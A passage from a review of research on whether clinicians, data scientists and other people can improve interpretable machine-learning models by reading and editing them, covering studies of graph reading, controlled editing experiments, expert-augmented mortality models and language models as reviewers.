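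The study measured usability, not whether the edits were right. It had no comparison group, and nobody checked the edited models against later repayments. The participants came from an online discussion board for the EBM software, so they may have been unusually interested in such a tool. The suggested tasks also influenced what they changed. The participant who wanted to consult finance experts evidently thought that editing the loan model required specialised knowledge, although Wang and colleagues had chosen that model because they thought it did not.

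One participant said that making functions monotone and removing small bumps had improved the accuracy of their own models in deployment. Performance on new cases is the right kind of evidence, but this was one person's account and included no figures.

### How well people read shape functions

An editor has to read a graph correctly before deciding whether to change it. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested how well twelve doctors at the Münster hospital could read such graphs. After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors studied eight graphs from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They judged statements about each graph, for example that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30.

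The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew the answer about two-thirds of the time (0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83). Specialists scored 89% and doctors still in specialist training scored 78%. When asked how sure they were that they understood a graph, the doctors gave a median answer of "certain", the second-highest of seven options. The researchers warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand these graphs.

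The doctors also decided whether they would include each function in a model. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 - (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The doctors' alpha was 0.01 (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.10), where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The researchers had chosen four functions that fitted medical knowledge and four that contradicted it, so doctors who judged them by that knowledge should have agreed much more often.

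Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They think the doctors disagreed about how medically valid a function had to be. Some accepted many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only those that matched their medical knowledge. The study was small, with twelve doctors and eight graphs, but even the top of the confidence interval indicates very weak agreement. In the later readmission study, three people discussed each function and agreed on 18 to remove, which does not show that a second team would have removed the same ones.

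Data scientists can miss faults in these graphs too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in US census data and gave eleven data scientists a model trained on it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used additive models from InterpretML, and the other five used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a less readable model's predictions.

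| Planted fault | Participants who noticed a problem |
|---|---|
| An age of 38 replaced the real age for 10% of high earners, causing a spike in the graph | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three different names referred to the same type of federal employment | 1 of 11 |

The scoring was generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing a problem. Some participants explained the faults away. One person using the additive model saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

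Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked what the score axis meant on graphs of single features. Only 1.9% described it accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. About 43% just repeated the axis title, and nearly half did not understand the axis. These figures combine people who saw additive models with people who saw SHAP.

Participants often mistook the score, which is in log-odds, for the model's prediction. An editor who made this mistake might raise a function by 0.1, expecting a patient's risk to rise from 10% to 20%, when it would actually rise to 10.9%.

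Additive models were still easier to use than SHAP. People who saw them answered more questions correctly, were more confident in their understanding and reported less mental effort. The researchers altered the graphs shown to about half of the participants so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment. People with more machine-learning experience tended to give lower ratings. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners or ordinary users misused such tools or trusted them too much.

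The people in these experiments did not edit a model, and most of the eleven data scientists were unfamiliar with the census data. The Münster team had the advantage of inspecting records from its own hospital. One physician on the team managed the department's data infrastructure, which may be why the team connected an odd clotting-test graph with a change in measurement procedure.

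## Controlled tests of whether human corrections help

The studies of clinicians and data scientists mostly recorded what people changed and what they thought of the tools. A few experiments have measured a model before and after people corrected it, or compared people who could make corrections with people who could not. Most involve news or text classification rather than additive models, and in some the program refits the model after each change, but they still test whether people can tell which parts of a model are wrong. Evidence about doctors and other specialists is especially scarce because, as Chen and colleagues point out, research on feedback has focused largely on technical experts.

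### Editing a news profile

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, tested a news recommendation website. The site builds a profile of weighted keywords from the articles a person opens, then ranks new articles by their similarity to it. One version let people see their profile and add or remove keywords, while the other hid the profile.

An earlier study found that editing improved poor profiles but usually harmed good ones. People in that study had to wait for the next batch of news to see what their edits had done. Ahn and colleagues expected editing to work better if the recommendations changed immediately, because people could then notice and undo their mistakes.

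Ten graduate students acted as analysts collecting articles on school security and food contamination. Each used the editable profile for one topic and the hidden profile for the other.

| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Collected articles that were relevant | 87% | 75% |
| Main events covered, food contamination | 75% | 60% |
| Main events covered, school security | 78% | 71% |

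The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile, and people who edited more tended to get worse ones. For school security, two students made no edits, and at least 94% of their top 20 recommendations were relevant. Another student removed 15 keywords and added one, and only 30% of that student's top recommendations were relevant. Among the other four students, the trend is about half as steep. Ahn and colleagues estimate that removing a keyword did about four times as much harm as adding one.

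Five people per topic are too few for a reliable estimate, and people who got bad recommendations may have edited more because of them. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because each student used both. It suggests that immediate feedback was not enough to prevent harmful edits. The students could see the list change, but they had no independent measure of whether it had improved.

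### Choosing words for a sentiment classifier

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, recruited 25 researchers and students with some machine-learning experience to improve a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each person's model learned from 400 reviews. The tool displayed 56 words one at a time, and the person decided whether the model should use each word. Beside each word, the tool showed the model's F1 score with and without that word, measured on 100 other reviews (the development set). F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

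On average, people removed 28 of the 56 words. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that the tool had never used. The improvement therefore did not carry over to the new reviews. The fall was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.23), so the experiment does not show that the edits did harm.

Choosing which words to remove by the displayed score can produce a false improvement even when every word is useless. Suppose that removing a word changes the predictions for ten of the 100 development reviews, and that each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or create one. There is a 38% chance that the removal corrects at least six of the ten, which the tool displays as a gain of two or more reviews. Someone who goes through 56 words accepting such gains will make many removals that do not improve predictions on new reviews.

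But Wu and colleagues estimated that a word's emotional strength influenced participants' decisions about three times as much as the displayed change in F1. An earlier experiment with 100 online workers gave similar results.

A word's ordinary meaning can also mislead an editor about what it predicts. In an example from Qu, Arguello and Wang, "problems" predicts a positive product review, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. An editor who deleted the word as an obvious mistake would remove useful information.

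Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations of people choosing features by meaning, by score or by both. They varied the dataset, the learning algorithm and the amount of data. Averaged over all conditions, none of the three methods had a reliable effect. But the simulated edits improved the models slightly with 500 examples for training and development, made no clear difference with 1,000, and made the models slightly worse with 5,000.

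This fits the earlier finding about news profiles. An editor's ordinary knowledge of individual words can fill many gaps in a model trained on few examples, but a well-trained model has already learned most of it. The result may not extend to the asthma problem, which more records would not fix.

The design also limited what a correction could achieve. Each model started with about 6,460 words and short phrases, so removing 28 words left nearly all of them in place. The program then retrained the model, which could use the remaining words and phrases to make up for the missing ones, as correlated features do in an additive model.

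### Corrections with explanations

The clearest benefit came from EluciDebug, a tool that sorts messages into two folders. It shows which words led to each prediction and lets people add words, remove them or change their weights. Wu and colleagues cite it as an example of people improving a model once they understand it.

In a 2015 experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to teach the tool to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. The tool began with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. The control group could label messages but not see explanations or edit words.

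| | Labelling only | Labelling, explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 40 |
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| Final F1, using the tool's list of words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The people who could edit words got better models than the control group with about a quarter as many labels. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and changed weights 18.3 times. Their models' F1 scores rose about twice as much per action as the control group's.

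The last row of the table gives results from after the experiment, when the researchers refitted both groups' models using all the words in the labelled messages. This time the control group's larger set of labels produced better models. Editing was therefore the better use of a small number of actions, but someone who can label nearly 200 messages in half an hour may get a better model by labelling them and letting the algorithm choose the words. The experiment introduced explanations and editing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

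*EXMOS* (2024) describes an experiment in which seventy healthcare workers, mostly in their twenties, tried to improve a model that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. They could change only the data, by dropping features, excluding patients with extreme values or applying automatic corrections, and the program then retrained the model. One group saw explanations of the data, such as distributions and missing values. A second saw explanations of the model, such as its most important features, and a third saw both.

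Of the 18 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 16 (89%) raised the model's accuracy. The paper reports that 59% of the 25 people who saw only explanations of the data did so, as did 40% of the 27 who saw only explanations of the model. These two percentages may be swapped, because 59% matches 16 of 27 people and 40% matches 10 of 25.

These percentages can't show whether corrections did harm, because the researchers asked everyone to finish with whichever version had scored highest, and people could return to the original model at any time. The success rate for each attempt is more informative. When people adjusted the data by hand, 75% of attempts beat the original accuracy in the group with both explanations, 64% in the group with data explanations and 46% in the group with model explanations, which saw only the model's important features.

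The researchers reported the same accuracy that participants were trying to raise. As in the experiment with film reviews, some of the gains may therefore have come from trying several versions and keeping the one that scored best by chance. The difference between the groups is harder to explain this way, although the group with both explanations may also have chosen among more versions. Every group received explanations, so the experiment does not show what people could have achieved without them.

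### Clinicians' rankings compared with the data

In these experiments, the data was treated as correct, and people were scored by how well they agreed with it. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues instead treated disagreement between experts and data as a reason to investigate both.

Researchers used the records of 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to train a model that predicts death in hospital. The model adds up the effects of 126 rules, each describing a group of patients. A rule might cover everyone over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Fifteen clinicians rated on a five-point scale whether belonging to each group raised or lowered the risk of death, without seeing how many of the patients had died. They took 41 minutes on average.

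The researchers ranked the rules twice, by the recorded death rate and by the clinicians' average answer, and calculated

difference = rank in the data - rank by the clinicians

A large negative difference means that the clinicians ranked a group's risk higher than it ranked in the records. The two rankings broadly agreed. Gennatas and colleagues then examined the rules with the largest differences in each direction.

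A difference can arise because a clinician is wrong about the disease, because the recorded value does not mean what its name suggests, or because the patients in the group share something else that the model has no data on. To distinguish these causes, the researchers looked for a missing variable that could explain the difference, obtained it from a later version of the records, and divided the patients by it.

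For coma scores, the missing variable was whether the patient had a breathing tube. Staff could not test the responses of patients with a tube, so the dataset gave these patients the lowest possible score. The clinicians correctly understood a low score as a sign of deep coma, but in this dataset it often meant only that the patient could not be tested. Among patients with a score below 8 in the later records, 28% of those without a tube had died, compared with 19% of those with one. The people who maintain the dataset confirmed the miscoding.

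Whether patients had a breathing tube also explained a disagreement about oxygen. The clinicians thought that a high ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supply was a good sign, but the rules gave these patients a higher risk than expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of all patients, and the dataset used the average, 332.6, in its place. A rule that selected ratios above 337 therefore left out the patients with missing values, most of whom had no tube. About 60% of the patients it did select had one.

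| Patients with a ratio above 337 | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|
| No breathing tube | 4.6% |
| Breathing tube | 13% |
| Both groups together | about 10% |

The patients without a tube had the low risk the clinicians expected. The model had been using the oxygen ratio partly as a sign of who had a tube. The large number of filled-in values also supports Chang and colleagues' explanation for the sudden drop near 332 in their EBM.

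Gennatas and colleagues attribute other differences to the clinicians, who underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, which are signs of kidney and liver trouble. Earlier studies support this explanation, since they linked both to a higher death rate.

The clinicians also ranked patients over about 75 whose other measurements were fairly good as higher risk than the data indicated. The evidence that this was an error is weaker because it comes from the same records. Doctors may admit very old patients to intensive care only if they are likely to recover, which would make old age look less risky than it is, as fast treatment did for asthma. The typical oxygen ratio in both of these age groups was also exactly 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements. Many of these patients had probably never had the measurement, perhaps because they seemed well, and the clinicians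 had no way to know that.

### Removing the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues then tested whether the model improved without the rules that clinicians disputed. They removed the most disputed rules first and measured AUC on three sets of patients.

| Test patients | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
|---|---|
| Held-out patients from the original records | AUC fell |
| The original patients, after the database team had recoded their measurements | AUC rose |
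| New patients from the following four years | AUC rose |

An ordinary held-out test would therefore have led the team to reject a useful correction, because the original test patients had the same coding problems as the training patients. But when only the 53 least disputed rules remained, AUC fell on the recoded and later patients too.

Removing disputed rules also reduced the amount of training data needed. In tests on the recoded patients, models built from the less disputed rules reached their best performance with about 400 training cases, while models that used all the rules needed about 800. Removing the disputed rules gave no such advantage when the training data also came from the recoded records.

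A second version of the method keeps every rule but makes disputed ones more costly to use. In its simplest form, training minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ (|difference_k| / s_k) |c_k|

where c_k is the weight of rule k and s_k measures how much the clinicians disagreed with one another about it. A rule gets a large penalty when the clinicians agree with one another and disagree with the data. The setting λ determines how far to trust the clinicians. Gennatas and colleagues warn that a team cannot choose λ with patients from the original records, because with enough data such a test will always favour ignoring the clinicians.

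This is the best evidence that experts' judgement can improve a medical model in conditions that differ from its training data. But all the patients came from one hospital, and the clinicians only rated the rules, while a program decided which to remove. It would also help to compare these removals with removing the same number of rules at random, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did in their study of concept removal.

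### Language models as editors and reviewers

Hiring fifteen clinicians is expensive, and a language model can read hundreds of graphs. In 2023, Lengerich, Caruana and other researchers gave GPT-4 the graphs of additive models as text, one at a time. GPT-4 could describe a graph, point out patterns that contradicted medical knowledge, and suggest causes and repairs. The researchers demonstrated this with examples from healthcare but did not measure whether the repairs improve a model.

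The asthma pattern would be a poor test of this ability because a language model's training data probably included descriptions of it. A better test would plant faults in unfamiliar data, as Kaur and colleagues did with data scientists, and count both the faults the language model finds and the sound patterns it marks for removal.

A language model that reviews edits on an expert's behalf would also need to judge as that expert does. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. The experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, had scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers changed the model separately for each expert, using either AlphaEdit or LoRA fine-tuning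 on a small number of that expert's scores. The next table shows how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's.

| Expert | Original model | AlphaEdit | Fine-tuning | Change when AlphaEdit also used the expert's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 33.8% | 34.2% | +2.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 31.9% | 43.5% | -2.9 |
| C | 2.3% | 23.3% | 29.1% | -2.3 |
| D | 9.4% | 20.3% | 45.9% | 0 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | -3.5 |
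| F | 15.3% | 28.2% | 27.8% | -0.8 |
| G | 15.0% | 31.7% | 31.0% | -13.3 |
| H | 14.4% | 34.4% | 32.8% | -3.3 |
| I | 14.3% | 38.6% | 33.7% | -4.3 |

AlphaEdit did better than fine-tuning for five experts, by at most 4.9 percentage points. It did worse for the other four, by up to 25.6 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits small adjustments, while fine-tuning can make larger ones.

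The small differences in AlphaEdit's favour may not mean much. For expert C, AlphaEdit's score corresponds to 10 correct answers out of 43 and the fine-tuning score to 16 out of 55, so the two methods may have been tested on different questions. AlphaEdit was also designed to change facts, and a person's way of scoring proposals is much less definite than a fact.

Lin and colleagues had also asked the experts to explain how they assigned scores. The last column shows, more surprisingly, that adding these criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts may have been unable to put everything they considered into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been describing reasons that they worked out later. A program that reapplies an edit using the expert's recorded reason may therefore not reproduce the expert's decisions.

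When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight scores, so it is a weak estimate of how often experts change their minds. But the changes show that even a model that had copied an expert's first scores perfectly would disagree with some of the later ones.

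The model did worst on the qualities that depend most on outside knowledge or personal values. At the best point in a series of AlphaEdit edits, it matched 44.5% of the scores for technical validity and only 6.6% of those for innovativeness. A language model could still help by flagging odd graphs, but these results give little reason to let it approve edits instead of an expert.

### Which safeguards have been tested

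In the film-review experiment, a final test on reviews that the tool had never used showed that the apparent improvement was false, but only after people had finished editing. *Orbit* (2024), which presents a tool for designing ranking systems, addresses a different mistake, generalising from a single case. It proposes showing individual examples and overall results together.

If a tool shows people the training data before asking for their opinion, the opinion partly repeats the data, and counting both exaggerates noisy patterns. One method estimates how much the data influenced people's opinions and corrects for it. In an experiment with 48 people, this improved the predictions of a sentiment model.

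The best-tested safeguard against a misleading dataset is testing the model on data that differ from the training records. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, tests on recoded and later records showed a benefit from expert input that the ordinary held-out test had missed. Dividing patients by a suspected missing variable can also help by showing why an expert and the data disagree.

There is less evidence for using second reviewers. Four of the 30 healthcare workers interviewed for *EXMOS* suggested that colleagues should approve changes, but the experiment did not include that step. Gennatas and colleagues averaged 15 opinions without testing how many they needed. A second reviewer might catch a mistake, but the doctors in Münster agreed very little about which graphs to accept, so a hospital would also need a rule for settling disagreements.

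Edit logs and undo buttons are common, and three of the healthcare workers asked for them. EluciDebug and GAM Changer both let people reverse their changes, but nobody appears to have compared the same tool with and without undo. A log helps only if someone later notices that an edit was wrong. The students with editable news profiles could restore any keyword with one click, but the recommendations they received were still worse.
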